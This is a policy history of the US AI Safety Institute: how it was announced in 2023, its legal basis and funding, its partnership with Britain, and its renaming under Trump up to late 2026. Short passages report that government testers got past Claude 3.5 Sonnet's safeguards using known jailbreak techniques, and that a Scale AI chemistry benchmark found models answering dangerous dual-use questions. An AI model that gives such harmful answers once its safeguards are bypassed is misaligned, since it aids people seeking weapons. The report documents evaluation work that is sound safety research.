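Officials described the new institute in five texts on 1 and 2 November 2023, and their accounts of its job differ. The White House gave the fullest account in its fact sheet, while Harris described the institute in a single sentence of her London speech. The Department of Commerce (2023) described it in a press release, and Raimondo did so in her prepared text for the Bletchley summit. NIST described it in a Federal Register notice of 2 November, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), which invited outside organizations to join the work.

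The table shows which functions each text assigns to the institute. Harris, for example, spoke at some length about discrimination and false images but didn't say the institute would deal with them. NIST's notice lists the consortium's tasks and mentions the institute only in the consortium's title and in web addresses, so a "no" in its column doesn't rule out that NIST meant the institute to do the work in some other way.

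| Function | White House fact sheet | Harris, speech | Department of Commerce release | Raimondo, prepared text | NIST notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models itself | Probably | No | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Writing guidelines and standards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Providing test environments | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labelling AI-made content | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
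| Countering discrimination | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Protecting privacy | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Informing regulators | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Working with foreign institutes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Guidelines and standards are the only function that all five texts mention, though the wording varies. Harris said the institute would "create rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models". The Commerce Department and Raimondo both wrote that it would "facilitate the development" of standards. Their wording better describes how NIST works, since it usually helps industry agree on a standard and can't impose one. Harris's listeners could easily have pictured a test that every model would have to pass before release, which neither the order nor the announcement provided for.

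### The fact sheet: a framework put to use

The White House wrote that the institute would "operationalize" NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, meaning it would turn general advice into steps people could carry out. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions. The framework advises the hospital to work out how the chatbot could hurt someone and to measure that risk, but the hospital has to invent the measurement. An operational version might include test questions, a way to score the answers and advice on what to do about a bad score. NIST acknowledged this gap in its notice, writing that using the framework would require "specific improvements in our ability to evaluate and validate AI systems".

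The word may also have helped politically. Congress had required the framework by law, and the Republican Frank Lucas had recommended building on it two weeks earlier. An institute that put the framework to use would seem to be continuing work that both parties supported. Later that month, in remarks prepared for prospective partners at NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute (USAISI) Workshop on Collaboration*, the speaker called the framework "our touchstone".

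The fact sheet is also the only text of the five that mentions regulators. It promised technical guidance that "will be used by regulators considering rulemaking and enforcement". The subjects were authenticating human-made content, watermarking AI-made content (embedding a hidden mark in it), discrimination by algorithms, transparency, and AI that preserves privacy. Much of this matches section 8(a) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register. There Biden encouraged independent regulatory agencies to consider new rules on matters including discrimination, privacy and the transparency of AI models, but he did not tell NIST to write guidance for them. The White House couldn't guarantee that these agencies would use the guidance, because they are largely outside a president's control and the order only encouraged them to act.

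The fact sheet goes furthest beyond NIST's tasks on discrimination. The order gave that work mainly to the Attorney General and the departments of Labor, Housing and Health. NIST's closest assignment was to help federal agencies apply minimum safeguards to their own AI, including checks for discrimination where appropriate. The order's definition of red-teaming also mentions "discriminatory outputs", so NIST could have covered them in its red-teaming guidelines. But neither assignment concerned a bank's loan program or a landlord's software.

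Under the fact sheet's version of its role, the institute could have helped with tenant screening, for example. The order told the housing department to issue guidance on how screening programs can break fair housing law. Besides legal knowledge, the department needs a sound way to measure whether a program rejects one group of applicants more often than another, and whether the difference has a legitimate cause. The institute could have written that method and the housing department would have applied it, so NIST would have influenced the treatment of private landlords without becoming a regulator.

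This broad range of concerns suited the fact sheet's intended readers. The fact sheet covered all of Harris's announcements, including the foundations' $200 million, part of which was for protecting workers and democratic rights. It also mentioned her July meeting with consumer, labour and civil rights leaders about AI. An institute concerned only with biological weapons and cyberattacks would have had little to offer these groups.

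### Harris's definition of AI safety

According to the White House's summary of the speech, archived by The American Presidency Project, Harris "defined AI safety". Her definition covers the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable people. Besides the man who loses his health plan and the father wrongly jailed, she described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and a public that can no longer tell fact from fiction. She asked rhetorically whether the last was "existential for democracy".

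Harris was arguing against the view that governments and companies should have an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats. In the background note that Bilbassy-Charters passed on to other reporters before the speech, a White House official said "many voices" wanted this focus. Harris usually replied by asking, "existential to whom?" The official added that she wanted action on both kinds of harm, and in the speech she called the catastrophic threats "profound" and said they demanded global action.

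Harris used "existential" both for dangers that could threaten humanity's existence, such as a pandemic started with an engineered virus, and for harms that can ruin one family's life, such as a wrongful arrest. She seems to have been aware of the shift, since she said that present harms "feel existential" to many people. Her argument only requires the smaller harms to be serious and certain enough to deserve attention now. But such a broad definition doesn't help a small institute decide what to do first.

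Harris's definition of safety also fits NIST as a whole better than it fits an institute for frontier models. An insurer's faulty algorithm could be a simple program that predicts costs, and facial recognition is a specialized technology that NIST had been evaluating for years. Testing the newest chatbot for dangerous capabilities would not help the man without a health plan or the father in prison. Labelling AI-made content could help with fake photographs and disinformation, but Harris said technology companies would do that work by creating new tools for consumers. She said the institute itself would write standards for testing models, which is a much narrower task than her definition of safety implies.

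### Raimondo's "frontier AI safety mission"

At Bletchley, Raimondo's prepared text began from the "unique dangers of the most advanced AI". She attributed them to misuse and to the risk that systems "may not operate as we intend". She said the consortium would advance the institute's "frontier AI safety mission". The text does not mention discrimination, privacy or the labelling of content.

Raimondo's text shares several phrases with her department's release, but the two differ in scope. The release promised test environments in which researchers could "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts". In her version, the environments would "evaluate both known risks and emerging risks at the frontier". Known impacts of AI include biased hiring programs, which are hardly risks at the frontier. She also dropped the release's promise of standards for authenticating AI-generated content.

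The narrower wording suited a summit about frontier AI, where her listeners included ministers and the heads of the companies building it. It also made the American institute sound like a natural partner for Sunak's, although the British plan was broader and included bias and other harms to society among the four areas for its first tests.

The provisions of the order that best match her text are the red-teaming guidelines, the test environments and the reporting rule for the largest models. She presented the institute as adding standards and "testing capability" to the combination of the reporting rule and the companies' voluntary commitments. The formal partnership with Britain was new. The order had required the Commerce Secretary to plan for cooperation with allies on AI standards, but it did not mention foreign safety institutes.

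### NIST's list of tasks

NIST wrote its notice for engineers and researchers it hoped to recruit, and the notice is the closest of the five to the order. The first six of the consortium's nine tasks follow the order, sometimes almost word for word. Where Biden asked for guidance and benchmarks focused on "capabilities through which AI could cause harm", NIST wrote "capabilities that could potentially cause harm". The other five tasks drawn from the order cover industry standards, secure development, test environments, red-teaming and the authentication of digital content. NIST added privacy-preserving machine learning, which means training or using AI without exposing the personal data involved. The order had asked it for less, mainly a guide to help federal agencies judge one such technique.

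The last three tasks don't match anything the order assigned to NIST. They concern the skills AI workers need, how people understand and use AI in different settings, and how the parties that build, supply and use a system depend on one another. They probably came from NIST's earlier plans, since the notice cites the agency's roadmap for the risk framework as well as the order. NIST also sought members with expertise in "AI Fairness", though none of the tasks was specifically about discrimination.

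The notice is stamped as filed at 8:45 a.m. Washington time on 1 November, about an hour before Vice President Harris announced the institute in London, so NIST had a detailed programme of work ready before the announcement.

A news release the next day put more emphasis on helping other organizations. In it, NIST (2023) wrote that the institute aimed to "measurably improve organizations' ability to evaluate and validate AI systems". Jacob Taylor, a senior adviser at the agency, described its responsibility as "helping industry understand how to manage the risks inherent in AI products". On this account, companies would do most of the testing and NIST would help them do it well.

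### Did the order ask NIST to test companies' models?

The red-teaming task in section 4.1(a)(ii) of the executive order required NIST to write guidelines "to enable developers of AI" to run the tests, not to run them itself. The neighbouring task was to start creating guidance and benchmarks for evaluations, but the order doesn't specify who would carry those evaluations out. NIST also had to help make testing environments available for others to use.

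Biden gave the Energy Department and Homeland Security more direct instructions than he gave NIST. The Energy Department had to build evaluation tools, and Homeland Security had to consult experts to "evaluate AI model capabilities" that might present weapons threats. He could have used similar words if he had wanted NIST to examine particular models.

The best argument on the other side is that nobody can write a good test without trying it out. If NIST drafted 200 problems to measure how well a model finds software flaws, it would have to run them on several existing models to check that the strong ones score higher than the weak ones and that the scores are stable. The order surely allowed this testing, but its purpose is to check whether the problems are any good. Judging whether a company's next model is too dangerous to release is a different job. For that, NIST would need the model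 before the public had it and a way to tell the company what it found.

The announcement seems to have added the job of running evaluations, though this depends partly on how one sentence in the fact sheet is read. It says the institute would work by "creating" guidelines and other tools "for evaluating and mitigating dangerous capabilities and conducting evaluations including red-teaming". If "conducting" goes with "creating", the institute would write guidelines and also run evaluations. If it goes with "evaluating", the institute would only write guidelines to help others run them, as the order required. The first reading is more likely because under the second, the guidelines would be for both "evaluating" and "conducting evaluations", which is redundant. But official prose is often repetitive, so this isn't conclusive.

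Two other passages support the first reading. The Department of Commerce gave the institute the lead in the government's AI safety work, especially in evaluating the most advanced models. That could mean coordinating testers at the Energy Department and elsewhere, but even this role went beyond the order, which did not put NIST in charge of their evaluations. NIST wrote in its 2 November release that the institute would work with other federal agencies to evaluate what AI systems can do and what harm they might cause. An agency that only published advice would have little need for such partners. The notice is less helpful because it refers to evaluating "test systems and prototypes" without specifying whose.

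None of the five texts explains how the institute would get access to an unreleased model. On the fuller reading of the fact sheet, the White House added testing such models to the institute's functions but gave it no power to require access, so its staff could test a model only if the company agreed.

### Reactions in November 2023

MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, based its description of the institute on the Commerce release and Harris's sentence. It covered standards, test environments and foreign partners, but left out that the institute was also supposed to help regulators deal with discrimination, because neither source mentioned it.

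Two Democrats in Congress, Representative Sara Jacobs and Senator Edward Markey, welcomed Harris's definition. The day before the speech, they had written to her urging the administration to keep promoting civil rights in AI policy. In a joint statement, *Following Speech on AI at US Embassy in London* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2023), they called her "inclusive definition of AI safety" a significant step. But they did not mention the institute, and they next asked for legislation.

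Civil society groups at the summit were more wary of institutes in general. In AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, they set out three priorities for any national or international institute that might come out of the meeting. The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology and several individual researchers. They wanted the following:

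- examination of AI systems in the settings where people use them, and not only in laboratories
- "unambiguous independence from industry influence", with access for outside evaluators on terms that regulators and researchers would set
- no delay to urgent protections, such as mandatory testing, while research continued

NIST's plans partly met the first demand, since one of the consortium's tasks was to study how people engage with AI in different contexts. But they conflicted with the second. NIST wrote that it would "rely heavily on engagement with industry", and it asked consortium members to contribute models, data and expertise. The groups argued that companies must not "mark their own homework", a phrase Sunak had used a week earlier to justify government testing. They thought a government institute was not enough if companies helped to shape its tests. However, an institute without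 legal powers can see companies' models only if the companies agree. The groups' solution was new legislation, which neither Harris nor NIST could enact.

Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, raised a related concern with the government leaders and company executives at Bletchley on 2 November. She warned of the risk of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" (Kak 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). Testing a model for dangerous capabilities does not address this risk, because a model could pass every test and still make its owner more powerful.

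The Center for AI Safety, a research organization concerned with catastrophic risks, saw the institute as a way for the government to learn. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter it published that month, grouped the American institute with new British and Singaporean bodies created to "empirically evaluate threats from AI systems". The newsletter explained their value through the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments need time to understand a technology before they regulate it, but by then the technology may have spread too widely to control easily. Governments that start testing early can reach that understanding sooner.

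The newsletter and the joint statement differ mainly over how much governments already knew. The civil society groups pointed to "a decade's worth of evidence" on discrimination, privacy and security, and saw no reason to wait for more. The Center for AI Safety was thinking of capabilities that might appear in the next generation of models, for which there was much less evidence. Both could be right about the harms they had in mind. Harris's definition included both sets of harms, so it did not settle which the institute should study first.

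AI companies' public statements were friendlier than the private worries Politico had reported, and focused on standards. When the consortium started in February 2024, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, called for "common standards around safe and trustworthy AI" and said Meta looked forward to working closely with the institute, according to TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*. Common standards could spare a company from having to pass a different test in each country.

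### The purpose as restated in 2024

Raimondo released a strategic vision for the institute on 21 May 2024, as the next AI summit opened in Seoul. According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the vision rests on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Its three goals are to advance the science of AI safety, to spread good safety practices, and to support the institutions and communities working on them. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, described its work more concretely at CSIS in July. She listed testing first, ahead of guidance and research, and said that the institute was building sets of evaluations "so that we can test new models prior to deployment". Because smaller models were improving quickly, she wanted the institute to choose which models to focus on by their new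 capabilities as well as by the computing power used to train them. She left lending and employment to existing regulators, so her account was much closer to Raimondo's focus on frontier AI than to Harris's full spectrum of risks. She also stated plainly that the institute would test models, which the fact sheet's wording had left ambiguous.

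## Setting up the institute without a law or a budget of its own

On 7 February 2024 Raimondo named the institute's first leaders, but her department's announcement left it unclear whether the institute existed yet. The Department of Commerce wrote that it "will be established" at NIST and, two sentences later, that it "was established" there. The November announcements had been just as inconsistent.

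No law or presidential order gives a founding date for the institute. NIST's Federal Register notice of 2 November 2023 set up the consortium of outside partners, not the institute. In a news release the same day, NIST wrote only that officials had "announced" the institute the day before. Some later accounts give dates that can't be right. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), from the office of Representative Valerie Foushee, traces the institute to the order of 30 October, which doesn't mention it. A FedScoop article about a 2026 bill puts its creation in late 2024, but it was already testing models by then.

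The institute's creation is probably best described as an announcement on 1 November 2023 followed by six months of building. It got a director in February, money from Congress in March and several of its first specialists in April. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) also describes a process, saying that over the past year officials had "established, staffed and stood up" the institute.

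### An office under existing law

The institute could start this gradually because it was a new office inside an existing agency and, unlike a licensing body, needed no new powers over companies. A cabinet secretary can usually set up an office to do work the law already allows, and Raimondo was in charge of NIST.

The best guide to the institute's legal basis is the end of the consortium notice, where NIST listed the laws it was relying on:

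- 15 U.S.C. 3710a, which lets federal laboratories make research agreements with companies, universities and other outside bodies
- 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, which covers NIST's work on AI, including the AI Risk Management Framework
- "15 U.S.C. 272b and 272c", almost certainly meaning subsections (b) and (c) of section 272, which set out NIST's general functions

Congress passed all of these laws before Biden signed his order, and none mentions an AI safety institute. NIST referred to the order elsewhere in the notice as a source of tasks and priorities, but did not list it as a legal authority. This distinction mattered when Trump revoked the order.

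Relying on existing law let Raimondo set up the institute quickly, without waiting for Congress to pass a bill or for the Senate to confirm her choice of director. But the institute could do only what NIST could already do, and a later secretary could rename it, shrink it or close it without asking Congress.

### How the consortium worked

NIST invited organizations to send letters explaining what role they would play and what expertise, products or data they would bring. It planned to accept complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis and to begin joint work no earlier than 4 December. In its news release, NIST (2023) asked for letters by 2 December, but the notice allowed organizations to apply later.

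Each organization that NIST accepted had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but can't pay its partners. The partners can contribute the same things as well as money, which suited an institute without a budget. NIST wrote that it wanted to use the consortium's "additional resources and capabilities" to meet the order's requirements. It also asked members for space to house researchers and hold conferences.

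A later agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, shows what such an exchange can produce. It was separate from the consortium but had the same legal form. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject and shared its knowledge of the risks. Scale had experts write 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and ran about 30 frontier models on them. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous. Scale published the test in October 2026, 20 months after the partners announced their agreement.

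The department announced the consortium on 8 February 2024, the day after it named the institute's leaders. By July the consortium had 280 members, Kelly said in a CSIS interview. They included the leading AI developers, universities, civil society groups, and health care and financial companies. The consortium had just formed task forces on subjects such as biosecurity and safeguards.

The number of members is a poor measure of how much work they did. NIST had warned applicants that it might not use what they offered, and an organization could benefit from being associated with the institute while doing little more than signing up. The consortium couldn't replace permanent staff, because someone at NIST had to organize the members' work and judge its quality.

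### The first leaders and staff

The House science committee began asking about the institute before it had a director. On 14 December 2023, three Republicans and three Democrats from the committee's leadership wrote to Locascio, the director of NIST, about the institute's establishment. They stressed the need for diligence in funding AI safety research, according to the Office of Representative Valerie Foushee. The signers included Lucas, the chairman who had complained about "haphazard" executive orders that October, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who later led the House effort to make the institute permanent. The committee doesn't set NIST's annual funding, but it would normally handle any bill to put the institute into law.

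Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on the order at the White House, as director. Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on the AI Risk Management Framework, became chief technology officer. Neither came from a company developing frontier models. Kelly was to manage the institute and coordinate its work with the rest of the government, while Tabassi would lead its main technical programs.

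The institute brought in that kind of expertise in April. Paul Christiano, whom Kelly called "my head of safety", had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Rob Reich, the Stanford philosopher, started the same day. He thought he was about the fifth person to join, which would mean the institute still had only a handful of staff almost six months after Harris announced it.

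Reich also cost the government nothing, which he called one of his chief qualifications. Stanford lent him to the institute, and he used his sabbatical to work there full time. He said American law allows universities and foundations to pay for people to work as government employees. He was probably referring to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which agencies often use to borrow academics. Such loans bring in experts quickly but are usually temporary. Reich left in January 2025, partly because he wanted to use the rest of his sabbatical for other projects.

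### "Couch change" and the $10 million

According to Reich, Congress never authorized or funded the institute, so the department had to build it with "couch change" left in its budget. He contrasted the institute with the department's much larger team for the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American semiconductor factories.

He was right that Congress had not authorized the institute. An authorization is a law that creates a body or program or allows it to continue, often with a suggested level of spending. An appropriation provides the money. Congress usually passes an authorization first, but it can fund something it has never authorized.

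Reich's statement about funding is too strong, because Congress did fund the institute. The Insights Association, a trade group for market researchers, reported that the 2024 spending law included $10 million specifically to set it up. Biden signed that law in March 2024, more than four months after the announcement. Until then the institute had to rely on NIST's existing money and staff, and "couch change" seems a fair description of its funding in those months.

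It may also fairly describe what followed. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the institute's successor "up to $10 million", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That wording sets a maximum but doesn't guarantee that the agency will spend it all. If the 2024 money came on similar terms, Congress was mostly giving NIST permission to spend part of its general budget on the institute, which Reich might not have considered funding.

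Either way, Britain was spending far more, and it had started earlier.

| Date | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | No director and no appropriation | £100 million over two financial years; researchers already at work |
| Early 2024 | A director and a chief technology officer from February | Two dozen researchers |
| Mid-2024 | About five staff in April, with more joining over the summer; $10 million for the fiscal year | Dozens of technical staff; about £50 million ($65 million) a year |
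| November 2026 | $10 million a year | About eight times as much |

The British figures for mid-2024 come from Allen, who put them to Kelly in their July interview, and she didn't dispute them. The 2026 comparison comes from the Associated Press. A trade association that supported a Senate bill on the American institute claimed that Britain had ten times the staff and ten times the money, according to a collection of endorsements from the Office of Senator Todd Young. The association had a reason to make the gap look large, but its estimate isn't far from the AP's.

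These figures leave out some help, such as the biologists and weapons specialists Kelly could call on at the Energy Department, whose salaries came from other budgets. But even with a generous allowance for that help, the US had much the smaller institute for testing AI models, which is odd because it had most of the leading AI companies.

### The agreement with Britain

Sharing work with the British institute was one way to make up for the difference. On 1 April 2024, Raimondo and Donelan signed the memorandum of understanding that Raimondo had promised at Bletchley. According to the Commerce Department's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, it took effect immediately. The two institutes planned to develop tests together and share technical research and information about the capabilities and risks of AI models. They also intended to run at least one joint test on a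 publicly accessible model and to explore staff exchanges.

A publicly accessible model was a sensible choice for a first joint test, because the institutes wouldn't need a company's permission to share it, as they would with an unreleased one. The rest of the agreement was mostly a statement of intentions. The department didn't mention any money for the joint work or any way for one government to hold the other to its promises.

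At first the Americans got most of the practical benefit. In July Kelly said that her staff had been able to use British work on sets of tests, and she mentioned Inspect, a testing platform that the British institute had made freely available. Her team, which had been hiring for only a few months, could therefore start with tools that a larger team had already built.

Raimondo expected more agreements like this one to grow into a global network of scientific bodies. The institute launched such a network in San Francisco that November with ten members, including the European Union, Japan and Kenya. Its purpose was similar to the British agreement's. Kelly wanted the members to avoid duplicating each other's work, because governments and companies were spending far less on AI safety than on AI development.

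### What was ready after 270 days

The order's main deadline fell on Friday 26 July 2024. Five days later, Kelly told Allen that three final documents had come out that Friday: the generative AI companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, the companion on secure software development, and the plan for work on AI standards abroad.

The institute also released its own draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, and gave the public 45 days to comment. The draft advises developers on how to stop people from deliberately using their models to cause harm, for example through cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, or fake images. It sets out seven objectives and recommends that companies publish more about their tests and safeguards.

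The advice was voluntary, but customers could press companies to follow it. Allen imagined a bank's chief technology officer reading it before buying a model from Google or Microsoft, then asking the seller to show that it followed the recommended practices. Kelly agreed that it might work this way. The bank could buy from another company if it didn't like the answer.

Kelly said that the government had not missed a single deadline under the order. This is a little generous to the institute, because its guidance on managing the most powerful models was only a draft. She expected to finish it by the end of the year, but NIST published a second draft on 15 January 2025 and invited comments until 15 March, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). Biden's order ended before the comment period did, so the institute never completed this part of its assignment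 while the order was in force. The delay is understandable given the small staff, and a second round of comments may have improved the advice.

The institute made faster progress on testing, which the order had not clearly assigned to it. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In November it published its evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers had used publicly known techniques to get past the model's safeguards and obtain answers it should have refused to give. On 18 December the institute published a report on OpenAI's o1, 13 days after the full version of the model was released publicly. The institute tested models before their release, but the public could not count on seeing the results by then.

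In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum that put the institute at the centre of the government's testing of advanced models. This gave it a clearer role than the 2023 order had, but the memorandum, like the order, was a presidential instruction that a successor could withdraw.

### Why revoking the order did not abolish the institute

In 2024 Obernolte and other representatives tried to establish the institute in law and fund it through a spending bill, according to Brookings, but it still had no authorizing law when Trump returned to office.

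The institute stayed open after Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Commentators had predicted in 2024 that it would disappear if he did so, which was reasonable because its stated purpose was to carry out the order.

Revoking the order cancelled Biden's instructions to the department, so NIST no longer had to produce the guidance he had asked for or meet his deadlines. But the order had not created the institute, and the new administration would have had to make a separate decision to close it. NIST could still study AI, write voluntary guidance and sign research agreements under the laws it had cited in November 2023. Its staff were still government employees, and its agreements with companies did not depend on the order.

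That month Trump ordered a review of Biden's AI policies and told officials to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The institute was an obvious candidate because Biden's appointees had set it up to carry out his executive order.

In March 2025, Reich said that Kelly and a few others had left voluntarily, but most of the people who had joined under Biden were still there. To his knowledge, no company had withdrawn from voluntary testing and no one had decided to cut the institute. He worried more about the administration's mass dismissals of probationary employees, who are generally recent hires with less job protection. The institute was new, so it would have had many of them.

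He thought the institute's narrow focus on national security had helped, because a Republican administration had as much reason as a Democratic one to worry about biological weapons and cyberattacks. This is plausible, though he had left before Trump took office and was judging from outside. If he was right, the institute was safer because it had followed Raimondo's account of its purpose more closely than Harris's.

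In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, dropped "safety" from the institute's name and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its mission statement also changed, according to MeriTalk. Neither Raimondo's original choice of name nor Lutnick's change required permission from Congress.

The consortium also outlasted the order. In a Federal Register notice of 29 May 2026, NIST (2026) renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and revised its research scope. Existing members didn't have to reapply, though NIST might ask them to sign amendments. NIST cited Trump's order of January 2025, his AI Action Plan and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 in place of Biden's order. That act is also the source of the section on AI that NIST had cited in 2023, so the consortium's legal basis had changed much less than the policies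 it served.

### Its position in December 2026

Congress has still not established the center in law, though both parties have supported bills to do so. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced one in February 2026 (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). On 25 June the House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's version, which would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure, Roll Call reported. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the committee vote as the latest step. The bill would give the center a firmer legal basis, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

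Trump has moved closer to the testing that Biden's officials wanted. In early June 2026 he signed an order under which the government will ask companies for up to 30 days of access to their most powerful models before release. CIO Dive reported that participation is voluntary and that NIST was one of four bodies with 60 days to decide which models qualify. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. The center had already signed its own testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, although NIST later took down the announcement without explanation.

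The center is still at NIST, but in the autumn it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". It has no permanent director. Chris Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could lead to political interference with its findings, while others think it might bring more influence and money. The AP story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also reports that the center has stopped publishing its research. It still publishes draft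 guidance, and on 24 November it asked for comments on how to measure "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone with a task, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).
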